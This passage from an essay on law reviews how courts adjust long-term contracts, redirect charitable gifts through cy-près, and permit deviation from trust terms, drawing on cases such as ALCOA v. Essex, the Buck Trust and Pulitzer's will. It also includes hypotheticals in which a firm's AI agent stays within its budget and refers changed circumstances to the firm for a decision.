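Essex had a good argument from the contract itself. It had bargained for a ceiling, and ALCOA could have bargained for a floor but had not. In the ethanol case, a ceiling had been enough to make the seller bear its losses. The judge distinguished that case by the size of the loss and how much of it the seller could have foreseen. He also thought that companies that had taken such trouble to limit their risks would not have meant ALCOA to carry an unlimited one. In his view, they had left out a floor because the danger seemed too remote to be worth more negotiation and drafting.

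He rejected the idea that people either know a fact or know that they don't know it. They usually have a range in mind. In an old Indiana case, both parties to a farm sale believed the farm was 133 acres. A surveyor measured it at 104.52, so they cut the price from $15,000 to $12,000. The farm later turned out to be 129 acres, and the seller recovered the value of the extra land because buyers and sellers accept the ordinary errors of surveying, but not an error of that size. In the same way, ALCOA had accepted the risk of earning one cent instead of four, but not the risk of losing ten.

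The judge granted relief on three grounds: mistake, impracticability and frustration of purpose. Mistake is the least convincing, because nothing was wrong with the index in 1967. It failed because of what oil producers and regulators did later. The judge called the companies' confidence in the index a mistake about a fact that existed in 1967, "essentially a present actuarial error", but the *Restatement*'s commentary excludes bad predictions from the law of mistake. The judge followed the rule's wording over the commentary. Allan Farnsworth, the professor in charge of the *Restatement*, had testified for ALCOA that he dropped the word "existing" from the phrase "existing facts" after about a dozen people told him, some of them in a hallway, that they disliked it. That is weak support for a ruling worth $60 million. Impracticability is the better ground, since it was designed for events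 that happen after a contract is made.

### A new price from the judge

ALCOA had asked for its actual costs to replace the index, but the judge gave it less. For the rest of the contract, Essex would pay either the price under the old formula or a price that gave ALCOA a profit of one cent a pound, whichever was higher, but never more than the original ceiling. If this order had applied in 1978, Essex would have paid about 11.5 cents a pound more, provided that the ceiling allowed it. The companies settled while an appeal was pending, so no higher court ruled on the order.

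American courts had usually either enforced a contract or ended it. In this decision, the court announced a willingness to adjust long-term contracts and called this willingness a "new spirit". *Equitable Reformation of Long-Term Contracts* (Zundel, 1982) describes it as a rejection of the courts' traditional reluctance to change what parties had agreed. Few American courts have followed the decision.

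Critics, whose arguments Lando reviews, doubt that judges can do this well. Alan Sykes wrote in 1991 that a court is unlikely to know when relief reflects the parties' attitudes to risk, or whether its benefits outweigh the harm of giving sellers less reason to prepare for trouble. Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott add that large firms would rather have judges enforce the contract as written, because judges do not understand the business well enough. A court known to be lenient also encourages every party with a losing contract to claim relief or threaten to.

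The order partly answers this objection, because the judge did not have to guess what aluminium was worth or what profit was fair. The one-cent profit was the bottom of the range both companies had expected, and the price ceiling was Essex's own term. Ending the contract would have been a cruder remedy, since Essex would have lost the long-term supply it had built its wire business on, and ALCOA could have sold the metal at market prices that had risen even faster than its costs. But few contracts leave such a good record of what the parties expected. Without one, a judge would have to choose the numbers, and the critics' objection would be much stronger.

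Other writers defend sharing the loss in some form. Michelle White would let courts set damages flexibly, and Leon Trakman thinks sharing can make sense when both sides could have reduced the loss, for instance by holding more stock. Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield reject sharing and want the party that can insure more cheaply to bear the whole risk. Pietro Trimarchi replies that affordable insurance against a sudden jump in production costs often does not exist. He thinks the purpose of relief is to prevent the disruption that financial distress causes.

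Lando's own answer depends on how often losses of different sizes occur. If a court lowers the threshold for relief, parties with somewhat smaller losses start to argue that they qualify, while parties with very large losses have less to argue about. Small losses are normally much more common, so leniency usually produces more disputes overall. The balance can change when very large losses are a real possibility, as in a long contract whose costs shift early. ALCOA's contract could still run for more than eight years when the judge ruled in April 1980, while the voyage of the *Christos* took about nine weeks.

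Each camp also has trouble explaining the contracts that businesses write. Firms keep their force majeure clauses narrow, which is odd if adjustment is so useful. But large companies with good lawyers also put vague clauses in their contracts and expect courts to enforce them, which is hard to square with the view that firms want judges to apply only precise words. Vagueness may help in a general crisis. According to Lando, Givati and colleagues argue that when either side could lose in court and neither could survive losing, both have a reason to settle and share the cost.

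### Asking before adjusting

American law had no procedure that required the companies to negotiate, but ALCOA did try to settle. Its chief executive met the president of Essex in July 1975, and ALCOA claimed that the two men had agreed to replace the index with actual costs. Essex denied this, and the judge rejected the claim. The companies later agreed on a temporary surcharge, which reduced ALCOA's loss in 1978 by about $400,000.

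Several other legal systems have a rule for this, known as hardship. If the balance of a contract changes drastically, the parties first try to renegotiate, and a court can adjust or end the contract only if that fails. A clear version appears in the UNIDROIT Principles, contract rules written by an intergovernmental institute in Rome. Parties and arbitrators can choose to apply them.

Article 6.2.1 states the ordinary rule that a party must perform even if performance has become more onerous. Article 6.2.2 defines the exception, which requires an event that fundamentally alters the balance of the contract, either by raising the cost of what a party gives or by lowering the value of what it receives. The event must occur, or become known to the disadvantaged party, after the contract is made. It must also be one that the party could not reasonably have taken into account, did not control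 and did not assume the risk of. The commentary in the first edition (1994) suggested that a 50 per cent change in cost or value would probably be enough, but later editions dropped the figure.

Under article 6.2.3 the disadvantaged party may ask to renegotiate, but it must ask without undue delay and give its reasons. Asking does not by itself entitle it to stop performing, and the commentary allows it to stop only in extraordinary circumstances. If the parties do not agree within a reasonable time, either can go to court. The court may end the contract on terms it sets or adapt the contract to restore the balance.

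French courts long refused to revise contracts because circumstances had changed. In 1876 France's highest civil court would not let judges raise the charges that the parties' predecessors had set in the 1560s for an irrigation canal in Provence. Article 1195 of the Civil Code changed the rule for contracts made from October 2016. If an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous for a party that had not accepted the risk, that party may ask the other to renegotiate, but must continue to perform during the talks. If the other party refuses or the talks fail, they can agree to end the contract or jointly ask a judge to adapt it. If they agree on neither within a reasonable time, either party may ask a judge to revise or end the contract. The parties can exclude the article in their contract.

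Under section 313 of the German Civil Code, a party may demand adaptation of a contract if the circumstances on which it rests have changed significantly, the parties would not have made the same contract had they foreseen the change, and the party cannot reasonably be expected to continue on the old terms. The court must take account of how the contract or the law distributes risk. If adaptation is impossible or unreasonable, the disadvantaged party may withdraw. The section has no separate stage for renegotiation. According to Lando, German courts have historically been more willing than American ones to reform contracts instead of ending them.

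In January 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the rent of a textile shop that the state had ordered to close for a month during the pandemic. A lower court had halved that month's rent. The federal judges agreed that the closure could justify an adjustment but rejected an automatic half share. They told the lower court to look at the tenant's actual losses, taking into account any state aid or insurance payments. The Massachusetts court excused all of Caffé Nero's rent for the period of its ban, so a German landlord could expect to keep more of the rent than Caffé Nero's landlord did.

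Renegotiation answers some of the doubts about judges, because the parties know their own costs and can make trades a court would never think of. The duty to keep performing prevents the burdened party from using a stoppage as a threat. But a supplier that loses money on every delivery may run out of money before the talks end, and the other side has little reason to hurry while it receives the goods at the old price.

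### The right to refuse a substitute

A party that has trouble performing a contract as agreed often offers a close substitute. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), the UK Supreme Court decided whether the other party must accept it. MUR had agreed to carry bauxite, the ore of aluminium, from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, and RTI had agreed to pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company. MUR announced that it was suspending performance under the contract's force majeure clause because the sanctions would hinder payment in dollars. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any conversion costs.

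The clause applied only if the affected party could not overcome the event with "reasonable endeavours". RTI argued that a reasonable carrier would have accepted the euros, and the arbitrators and a majority of the Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that reasonable endeavours are efforts to perform the contract as agreed, and this contract required dollars. A party may insist on what it was promised unless the contract clearly removes that right. The judges also valued certainty, because a business needs to know at once whether it may suspend performance, without first working out whether a substitute would harm it.

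The decision seems hard on RTI, whose offer would have cost MUR nothing. American law differs for sales of goods. Under section 2-614 of the Uniform Commercial Code, if government regulation blocks the agreed means of payment, the seller may hold back the goods unless the buyer offers a commercially equivalent means. The section also requires the buyer to accept a reasonable substitute when the agreed type of carrier is unavailable. The advantage of the English approach is that nobody has to decide what counts as equivalent, but the American one keeps a deal from failing over a difference that matters to neither side.

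### A coach strike in Lyon

Suppose the Lyon conference is going ahead as planned. In the spring the firm's AI agent booked coaches for 12,000 euros, and it has committed another 70,000 of the 90,000 euros it may spend. In August some drivers strike, and hiring replacements raises the coach company's costs by 14 per cent. The company asks for another 1,680 euros. None of the rules above is about AI agents, so what follows is inferred from them.

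The company has no good legal claim to the money. The increase is about the same as in *Transatlantic*, and a French court would be unlikely to call it excessively onerous. The agent can reply that the booking stands at the agreed price and mention the request in its next report to the firm. If the agent had not yet booked, it could go ahead and pay 13,680 euros, because the total would be within the limit and the coaches would still meet the firm's needs.

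If the strike spreads and the cost triples to 36,000 euros, the company has a stronger case. An increase of 200 per cent exceeds the figure in the ethanol decision and far exceeds the one UNIDROIT once suggested. The company may still fail if a court thinks that a transport firm should have foreseen a strike or could have settled it. But if French law governs the booking and the parties did not exclude article 1195, the company may ask to renegotiate, though it must keep preparing to drive during the talks.

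The agent should forward that request the same day to someone who can change the contract, along with the price of other coaches and an estimate of what happens to 300 guests if none arrive. Agreeing to pay 36,000 euros would take total spending to 106,000, which the January instruction forbids. Refusing to talk is also a decision for the firm, since it could lead a court to revise the contract. The company might offer tram tickets and two minibuses in place of the coaches. Under the reasoning in *RTI*, the firm could turn that down, but it might be glad to accept. The agent cannot tell from the words "coaches" and "90,000 euros" whether the firm would accept.

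Without a booking, the limit rules out paying the new price but leaves open what to do instead. The agent could stay within 90,000 euros by printing fewer programmes, ordering a cheaper lunch, or dropping the coaches and sending everyone a map of the metro. But somebody at the firm may know that a third of the guests cannot manage the metro stairs.

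## Redirecting a charitable gift: the anti-slavery bequest and the Buck Trust

ALCOA and Essex could talk to each other when their price formula failed, but the founder of a charity is often dead by the time a gift can no longer be used as intended. Because a charitable trust can last forever, the money may remain for centuries after its purpose is gone. Under the doctrine of cy-près, courts can redirect a charitable gift to a purpose near the original one when the original has become impossible to carry out. The name comes from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine* (Ryan, 2023) describes the doctrine as placing judges in the shoes of the settlor, the person who created the trust. Cy-près applies to a trust's purposes, and courts have a separate power to change the means and the administrative terms.

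### Francis Jackson's will

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861. His will gave a board of trustees $10,000 for books, newspapers, speeches and lectures that would end slavery by turning public opinion against it. It gave the same board another $2,000 to help people who escaped from the slave states. It also gave $5,000 to Wendell Phillips, Lucy Stone and Susan B. Anthony to campaign for laws giving women the vote and the other civil rights that men had. Jackson's three children would receive the income from the rest of his estate for life, and the capital would eventually pass to the two causes.

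The executor asked a court whether the gifts were valid, and some of the family argued that none of them were. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court answered in January 1867, in *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others*. While the judges were considering the case, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery throughout the United States, which changed the question before them.

The judges held that both anti-slavery gifts were valid charities when Jackson died. They struck down the gift for women's rights because its only aim was to change the law, which did not legally count as a charitable purpose. The third of the estate meant for that cause therefore went to Jackson's heirs. His daughter Eliza Eddy later left Stone and Anthony sums that matched her inheritance from him, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's 1885 decision in *Bacon v. Ransom*.

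The family's lawyers also argued that abolition had fulfilled the purpose of the anti-slavery gifts. Jackson had wanted to free slaves, they said, and had given nothing to feed or educate them. The slaves were now free, so the lawyers claimed the remaining money for the heirs.

The court found that the will had a wider purpose than abolition. Jackson had hoped that the anti-slavery board would become permanent and attract other people's donations. He wanted the women's rights board to last until women had equal rights, but he set no end point for the anti-slavery board. The court took his immediate purpose to be the moral education of the public and his ultimate purpose to be a better life for black Americans, and abolition had completed neither. The judges also read the gifts together, and treated the money for fugitives as evidence that Jackson wanted to help enslaved people as well as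 end slavery.

The Massachusetts judges relied on two English charities for freeing captives, which show how much the wording of a gift matters. Lady Mico left £1,000 in 1670 to redeem poor slaves, without saying where. The money grew a hundredfold, and in the 1830s, after Britain had abolished slavery in its colonies, a court applied it to schools for the newly freed people there. Thomas Betton left half the income of his fund in 1723 to redeem British slaves in Turkey or Barbary (the North African coast), but for a century hardly any were found. His money went to charity schools in England and Wales, because he had limited the gift to slaves in those two places and another part of his will supported charity schools. The judges thought Jackson's gift was more like Lady Mico's.

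### Schools or a newspaper

The court asked a master, an official who hears evidence and reports back, to propose new uses. The fund for fugitives had $1,049.90 left. The trustees all wanted to spend it on poor people of African descent in and around Boston, and the court agreed, adding a preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

The trustees disagreed about the larger fund. Four of the seven wanted to split it between the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper that sold no more than 3,000 copies, and the New England branch of the American Freedmen's Union Commission, which ran schools across the South. The other three wanted the schools to have all of it. The master sided with those three. He thought a struggling newspaper would do very little for the freed slaves, and that educating them was the aim closest to freeing them. The court approved his plan.

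The majority had a reasonable argument. Jackson had named newspapers and speeches as his means, and a campaigning newspaper seems a more direct way to provide "moral education of the people" than a school for freed slaves. But the court preferred a new purpose close to Jackson's ultimate aim over one close to his means. The newspaper's politics may also have counted against it. It was calling for new laws and for the impeachment of the president, and the court had just held that a gift to change the law was not charitable.

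The four trustees did not give way. In *Attorney General v. Garrison*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reports that they thought no more than $5,000 should go to the purpose the court had approved. According to papers listed in Umbra Search, a catalogue of archive collections, the divided board had paid nothing to any organisation. The court removed all four. They included Wendell Phillips, whom Jackson had chosen as the board's president, and Jackson's brother Edmund. The four had known Jackson and the judges presumably had not, but knowing the author of an instruction well does not give anyone the power to change it.

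### The three classic conditions

The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, a 1959 summary of American trust law, contains the classic version of the rule. The rule has three conditions, which Dale (1987) quotes in full in *The Buck Trust*. The settlor must have put property in trust for a particular charitable purpose. That purpose must be or have become impossible, impracticable or illegal to carry out. The settlor must have shown a more general intention to devote the property to charity. If all three conditions hold, the court directs the property to a charitable purpose within that general intention.

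General charitable intent is a wish to support a charitable aim broader than the project the settlor named. Someone who leaves money to a village school may want to support education in the village, or may care only about that school. If the school closes, a court can redirect the money in the first case. In the second, the gift fails and the money normally goes to the heirs.

The impossibility condition limits what a court may do even when the donor's general intent is obvious. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that a court may not change a donor's directions for reasons of "policy or convenience" as long as trustees can carry them out.

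The judges had reason to insist on this, because cy-près had a bad reputation. The English Crown had claimed a separate power to reassign gifts made for purposes the law did not tolerate, and used it with little regard for the donor's wishes. One man left money for an assembly to read Jewish law, and the Crown gave it to a Christian chapel in a foundling hospital. The Massachusetts court held that this power belonged to the Crown and that no American court could exercise it.

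### Waste as a further ground

Two more recent American texts relax the classic conditions. One is the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute from 2000 that most states have adopted in some form. Section 413 lets a court redirect a gift when its purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or "wasteful". In those cases the trust does not fail, and the property does not go back to the settlor's heirs. In effect, the code presumes general charitable intent, which the older rule required someone to show. A clause that sends the property to a private person overrides the court's power only if the property returns to a living settlor or the trust is less than 21 years old.

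Section 67 of the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* (2003) makes the same two changes unless the terms of the trust provide otherwise. It also requires only that the new purpose reasonably approximate the old one, a looser standard than "as near as possible".

The usual example of waste is a fund that has grown far beyond what its purpose needs. Suppose a trust earns 100,000 euros a year to maintain a village fountain that costs 5,000 euros a year to run. Spending the rest on marble and gold leaf for the fountain would be wasteful, and a court could redirect the surplus while keeping the fountain running. If the trust earned only 5,000 euros, spending it on the fountain would not be wasteful, even if books for the village school would do more good. The *Restatement*'s commentary states that a merely better use for the money does not make the present use wasteful.

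Most redirections are undramatic. A table of state rules from the National Center on Philanthropy and the Law describes a Colorado fund that paid the hospital bills of a fraternal society's members. In 1993 a court allowed the fund to pay for their other health care too.

### The spirit of the gift

English law deals separately with whether a gift may be redirected and where it should go. *Charities Act 2011, Section 62* lists when a charity's purposes may change. The trustees may have already fulfilled the purposes, or may be unable to carry them out according to the directions and the spirit of the gift. The purposes may need only part of the money, or may no longer be charitable in law. Someone else, such as the state, may now provide for them adequately. The widest ground applies when the purposes no longer provide a "suitable and effective" way of using the property, given the spirit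 of the gift and present social and economic conditions.

This last ground is fairly close to a test of efficiency, though the reference to the spirit of the gift limits it. English law is also less strict about general intent than the classic American rule, because it requires that intent only when a gift fails at the outset. Once a charity has received the money, the heirs normally have no claim to it.

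When an occasion for redirecting a gift exists, *Charities Act 2011, Section 67* (2011) requires the court or the Charity Commission, the regulator, to consider three factors in choosing a new purpose. These are the spirit of the gift, the desirability of a purpose close to the original, and the need for one that is suitable and effective today. Section 61, in *Cy-près powers and assistance and supervision of charities by court and Commission* (2022), requires trustees to seek redirection when the case calls for it.

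The considerations in section 67 can conflict. The National Fund began in 1928 with an anonymous gift intended to help pay off Britain's entire National Debt, but the debt grew much faster than the fund. According to Casemine, a legal database, the trustee proposed spending the money on general charitable purposes in the United Kingdom, while the Attorney General proposed using it immediately to reduce the debt. WTLR's *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd* (2022) reports that the judge understood the spirit of the gift as benefiting the nation by trying to free it from debt and encouraging others to join in.

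According to WTLR's *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd v HM Attorney General* (2024), the judge chose the Attorney General's plan even though he found that it would have a "negligible effect" on the economy. This donor had chosen something unusual, and "general charitable purposes" would have fitted almost any donor, although a fund making grants to hospitals or schools could surely have done more visible good.

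### A park that went back to the heirs

Augustus Bacon, a US senator from Georgia, made a will in March 1911 that left land in Macon for a public park. The park was for the city's "white women, white girls, white boys and white children" (quoted in *Evans v. Abney*, Supreme Court of Georgia, 1968). The city ran the park, called Baconsfield, on those terms for decades. When segregation of public facilities became unlawful, private trustees replaced the city, but the US Supreme Court held in 1966 that the park must still admit everyone.

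Bacon's purpose, as written, was now illegal. The Georgia courts could have used cy-près to drop the racial restriction and keep the park. They refused because they considered the restriction essential to his plan, and so found no general charitable intent that an integrated park could serve. The trust failed, and the land went to his heirs.

Black residents of Macon appealed. According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court argument, their lawyer conceded that Bacon would have objected to black people using the park, but said that closing it also went against his wishes. Bacon had never considered choosing between an integrated park and no park, and the will did not indicate which he would have preferred.

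In January 1970, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the appeal by five votes to two in *Evans v. Abney*. Justice Black, writing for the majority, accepted the Georgia courts' finding that Bacon wanted the park to remain whites-only forever. The majority also held that a state court does not unconstitutionally discriminate when it applies ordinary trust law to a failed gift. The Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day Jan 26, 1970* quotes the majority's remark that there was "reason for everyone to be disheartened", and adds that a strip mall now stands on the site.

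The result depended on how broadly the courts described Bacon's purpose. If he wanted a park, the law had removed only the racial restriction, but if he wanted a park for white people, the law had made his purpose impossible. Jackson's heirs had argued for a similarly narrow description and lost. The Georgia courts had better evidence for theirs, because Bacon had written that the two races should not share recreation grounds. But he wrote that when segregation was lawful and he could have both the park and the restriction, so it is weak evidence of what he would have chosen once he couldn't have both.

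The Uniform Trust Code avoids much of this guesswork. Bacon's will did not say what should happen if the park could no longer exclude black people, so under section 413 the trust would presumably have survived and his heirs would have received nothing. This rule seems better for the public, but it is not necessarily more faithful to Bacon, who may well have preferred his family to have the land.

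### A fortune for Marin County

Beryl Buck, a childless widow, lived in Ross, a town in Marin County, just north of San Francisco. She died on 30 May 1975. Her will left most of her estate to care for the needy in Marin and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes "in that county". Dale reports that she had made five wills since 1961, all confining the money to Marin. All five named the San Francisco Foundation, which makes grants in five counties around the bay, to distribute it.

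Her wealth was mainly in 69,156 shares of Belridge Oil, a small company that owned large reserves of heavy crude. The shares had been trading between $85 and $126. In 1979 Shell bought the company for $3,665 a share. The figures below come from Dale, the San Francisco Foundation, and the business school case *The San Francisco Foundation* (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998).

| Date | Value of the gift |
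|---|---|
| Mrs Buck's death, 1975 | $7.6 million |
| Valuation for estate tax | about $11.7 million |
| Sale to Shell, 1979 | $253.5 million |
| Early 1980s | $360 million |
| Early 1987 | about $450 million |

Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the United States and had about 7 per cent of the Bay Area's population. The trust produced roughly $30 million a year, or about $130 per resident. The San Francisco Foundation's grants in Marin were three times what it spent in all the other Bay Area counties combined. The foundation now admits that some of these grants were questionable, such as $20,000 to hire a swimming coach for a homeowners' association whose charitable work consisted of running a clubhouse and pool for its own members.

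The foundation could change the restriction itself or ask a court to change it. Its governing documents gave it a "variance power" to alter a donor's purposes without going to court, but only if its distribution committee agreed unanimously. In January 1984 four members voted for a change, two voted against and one abstained. The foundation treated this majority as sufficient authority to go to court. John Cook, Mrs Buck's neighbour and lawyer, testified that he had not known about the variance power and would not have recommended the foundation if he had.

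The petition asked for permission to spend an unspecified part of the income in the four other counties, starting after three years. According to the Marin Community Foundation's *Our History*, the petition argued that the fund's growth and Marin's relative wealth made it "impracticable, inexpedient and inefficient" to honour the restriction. It did not claim that the restriction was illegal or impossible to follow, or that Marin's needs had all been met.

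Nobody doubted Mrs Buck's general charitable intent, so the case depended on the word "impracticable". Dale writes that almost all legal observers thought existing decisions did not define the word broadly enough to cover the foundation's case. The foundation's own files also weakened its case. In January 1983 its director, Martin Paley, had written that worthwhile applications from Marin exceeded the available income and would do so for at least five more years. A consultant hired by the foundation concluded that no amount of giving was likely to remove a community's needs. The foundation had also known about the sale to Shell when it accepted the money.

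The trial began in February 1986 before Judge Homer Thompson. He excluded evidence about needs in other counties. This makes sense if a greater need elsewhere does not make a gift impracticable. The foundation could still try to show that its spending in Marin was inefficient, and its staff testified about the weaknesses of grants they had made. The charities that had received those grants were furious. In July the foundation dropped the petition and resigned. A group of 46 objectors continued the petition, and the judge denied it on 15 August. He found that Mrs Buck had wanted the trust to serve Marin "irrespective of its value".

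Nobody appealed, so the case produced no precedent from a higher court. The trust paid more than $12 million in lawyers' fees, slightly more than the tax authorities had thought Buck's shares were worth.

The new Marin Community Foundation took over, and the court chose three major projects for the trust to support. The Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund* describes hearings on 21 proposals that were supposed to benefit "all humankind". The San Francisco Foundation seems wrong to have called this the judge's own version of cy-près because, as Dale points out, the will limited where the trustees could spend the money but not who could benefit from it. A research centre in Marin whose work helps patients in Ohio complies with the will as written.

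### The case for efficiency and the case for the donor

People who want a wider form of cy-près point out that a charitable trust may last forever and usually avoids tax because the public benefits from it. If public benefit justifies these privileges, they argue, the public can reasonably object when the money does much less good than it could. The judges in Jackson's case gave the public's interest as a reason for courts to have more discretion over charities than over private trusts. Donors also cannot foresee what a county will need in fifty years, and critics have long complained about the "dead hand" of founders who control money long after their death.

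This argument is strong when a purpose is nearly useless. It is harder to apply when a purpose is merely second best, because almost every charitable gift could do more good somewhere else. If efficiency had decided the Buck case, it is hard to see why the money should have been kept within the five counties, since a dollar would probably have achieved more in a poor country than in Oakland. The petition was limited to those counties because the foundation served them, a reason unrelated to efficiency.

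John Simon, a Yale law professor who supported the foundation, observed that most foundations match the breadth of their work to the size of their funds. A few million dollars for one county would fit that pattern, but several hundred million would not. He called the fund's growth a "posthumous surprise" and asked whether Mrs Buck would have wanted to be the one exception. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that she thought the shares were worth $10 million.

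Simon's argument is better than the petition's because it is based on what Buck would have wanted instead of what would do the most good. But it needs evidence of her wishes, and that evidence was mixed. Cook said that Buck knew the company well and believed the shares were worth far more than the market price, so some growth would not have surprised her. He was sure that she would have wanted the Marin restriction whatever the amount, and she had repeated it in five wills. But as far as anyone knows, nobody ever asked her whether she would still want it if the gift were worth $250 million.

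Defenders of donors also worry that people may give less if they expect a foundation to change the purpose of their gifts after they die. This is plausible, but Dale knew of no data on it. He suggested checking whether giving fell in Britain after a 1960 statute widened cy-près there. The worry applies even if judges are wise, because a trustee who asks for more freedom over a fund has an interest in getting it, and the donor cannot come to court to object.

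The petition would probably have failed even under the newer American rule. Wasteful spending requires something like a surplus, and Paley's memorandum described a shortage of money for good applications. The foundation would have had a stronger case under the English ground of "suitable and effective" use, which lets a court consider present social and economic conditions. But it would still have had to explain how the spirit of a gift made out of affection for Marin extended to the rest of the Bay Area.

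If the law allowed courts to override a restriction whenever a fund grew unexpectedly, lawyers would soon word wills to prevent this. Dale suggests they would simply add a sentence to the effect of "I really mean it!"

### Visa fees that nobody has to pay

Suppose the firm told its AI agent in January to reserve 5,000 of the 90,000 euros for the visa fees of speakers from outside the EU. In June, before any speaker has applied, France abolishes the visa requirement for all such speakers. Applying charity law to the firm's budget is again an inference.

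The agent cannot spend the money as instructed. To find the nearest purpose, it has to work out why the firm reserved the money. Most likely, the firm did not want its speakers to have to pay to enter France or to be put off by the cost. In that case, the nearest purpose is paying any other charge for entering the country, such as the fee for a travel authorisation that replaces the visa. Paying the speakers' train and air fares is a little further from the original purpose, and paying for their hotel rooms is perhaps further still.

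The rest of the instruction may change this order, just as Jackson's gift to fugitives helped the judges interpret his other gift. If the firm has written elsewhere that speakers must pay for their own travel, fares are not a near purpose. If the firm reserved the money only because visas were compulsory, without any wider wish to support speakers, the purpose has ended and the 5,000 euros should go back into the general budget.

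Suppose the agent has read complaints about the sound system in the Lyon hall. For 5,000 euros it could hire a much better one, so that all 300 guests would hear the talks properly. That may well be the best use of the money, but it is not the nearest one, because it is unrelated to getting speakers into the country.

The better sound system was just as attractive in May, when the speakers still needed visas, and nobody would have thought the agent entitled to spend the visa money on it then. The change in the law frees that money but gives no new reason to spend it on the sound system. If an agent treated every better use as permission to redirect money, it would have to reconsider the whole budget every day, and the firm could never rely on money staying reserved.

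The firm also differs from Jackson and Mrs Buck in that it can answer a message and still owns the money. Courts look hard for a near purpose partly because the alternative may be to give a charity's money to the heirs. If the agent does nothing, the 5,000 euros stay in the firm's account and no harm follows. The agent should therefore hold the money, report that the visas are no longer necessary, and propose the nearest use it can find. It can also suggest the sound system, as long as it presents this as a new idea rather than a way to carry out the old instruction. The case is easier if a speaker needs a 20-euro travel authorisation by midnight, because paying for it serves the firm's purpose on almost any reading.

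## Changing the means to save the end: Pulitzer's newspaper and the Barnes collection

Courts usually redirect a charitable gift because nobody can carry out its original purpose. More often, a trust's purpose can still be achieved, but one of the settlor's directions now hinders it. A will may forbid trustees to sell a business that is losing the family's money, or fix the opening hours of a gallery that needs more visitors to pay its bills. Equitable deviation lets a court change the terms of a family or charitable trust to further its purposes when circumstances arise that the settlor did not anticipate.

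### A ban on selling the *World*

Joseph Pulitzer, who owned newspapers in New York and St. Louis, died in 1911. In a March 1909 codicil (an amendment to his will), he had put his shares in both newspaper companies in trust for his family. The trustees, who by 1931 were his three sons, could sell the St. Louis shares whenever they thought best. The Press Publishing Company published the New York papers, the *World*, the *Sunday World* and the *Evening World*. But the codicil gave the trustees no power to sell shares in that company "under any circumstances whatever". Pulitzer wrote that he had sacrificed his health to build up the *World*, and he told his sons and descendants to preserve it as a public institution, run "from motives higher than mere gain".

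Early in 1931 the company agreed to sell its newspapers, and the sons asked a surrogate, a New York judge who handles estates, to authorize the sale. Surrogate Foley, in *In re the Estate of Pulitzer* (1931), found that the three papers had lost an average of about $812,000 a year since 1926. They lost nearly $2 million in 1930 despite savings of $1.25 million, and were forecast to lose $2.5 million in 1931. The company's reserves would last three more months at most. The decline had begun at least two years before the crash of 1929, and the specialists the sons hired to rebuild advertising and circulation had not reversed it.

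The sons' lawyers argued that the ban covered the company's shares but not its newspapers, and that Pulitzer's "earnest wish" for the *World* guided his sons as individuals and not as trustees. Foley saw some support for these arguments but preferred a broader ground. He held that when a trust is about to lose a substantial asset, a court can protect the beneficiaries by reading a power of sale into the will, even if the will forbids the sale. Other courts had done much the same. One had authorised the sale of George Jones's shares in the *New York Times* in 1893, against the terms of his will, and another had let trustees sell a Kentucky business after Prohibition made it unprofitable.

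Foley took Pulitzer's dominant purpose to be a fair income for his children and an undiminished fund for his grandchildren. He reasoned that a man of such business ability could not have wanted the papers to continue out of "mere vanity" until they had used up the whole fund.

This is harsh on Pulitzer, who had given a reason other than vanity or income for keeping the *World*. Foley also presumed Pulitzer knew that New York courts would sometimes imply a power of sale. But if he did, the words "under any circumstances whatever" look like an attempt to stop them. A better defence of the ruling is that the ban no longer served either of Pulitzer's purposes. Only three months of reserves were left, so obeying the ban would have cost the family its money without keeping the *World* in print for long.

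### Which terms a court can change

*Just What the Doctor Ordered?* (Goldman, 2005) describes the older American rule for charities, from section 381 of the *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*. A court may let trustees depart from a term if obeying it is impossible or illegal, or if, because of circumstances the settlor neither knew of nor anticipated, obeying it would "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes. Section 66 of the *Restatement (Third)* is less strict. It still requires circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, but the change need only further the trust's purposes.

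Section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code uses nearly the same test. In the version Massachusetts adopted, *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 412*, a court may change a trust's terms or end the trust, and any change must follow the settlor's probable intent as far as practicable.

Both of the newer texts cover two kinds of term. Administrative terms govern how trustees run the trust, such as what they may sell or how they should invest. Dispositive terms, which the *Restatement* calls distributive, set who receives what and when. Pulitzer's ban on selling was administrative, while his division of the income among his sons and others was dispositive. Suppose a father's trust pays his daughter 1,000 euros a month and keeps the capital for her children. If she has a stroke that he never anticipated, a court could change the dispositive terms so that the trust pays for her nursing. Some states are more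 cautious. The Iowa Legislature's *Modification of administrative provisions by court for change of circumstances* keeps the older, stricter test and applies it only to administrative terms, though it lets a court order trustees to do things the trust forbids.

Section 412 also has a second rule, which lets a court change administrative terms that have become impracticable or wasteful or that impair the running of the trust, even if the circumstances were anticipated. Foley thought Pulitzer must have considered that his papers might become unprofitable. In a case like Pulitzer's, that finding would count against the sale under the first rule, but it would be irrelevant under the second, so a court could still lift the ban.

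Probable intent is easiest to establish when the settlor recorded his reasons. Albert Barnes, who founded an art school and gallery outside Philadelphia, ordered the gallery to close every July and August. In a 1946 letter he explained that summer heat and moisture affected the paintings, and that $30,000 of air conditioning had not solved the problem. The foundation installed a better system in 1995, and three years later a judge let the gallery open in summer because he found that Barnes would have welcomed the new technology. The judge departed from Barnes's order rather than reinterpreting its words. Goldman, who criticises several other rulings about the foundation, considers this one plainly right.

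### The boundary with cy-près

Deviation leaves a charity's purpose unchanged, unlike cy-près, which the San Francisco Foundation sought in the Buck case. A court that uses deviation does not need to look for a general charitable intent, because the money still serves the purpose the settlor chose.

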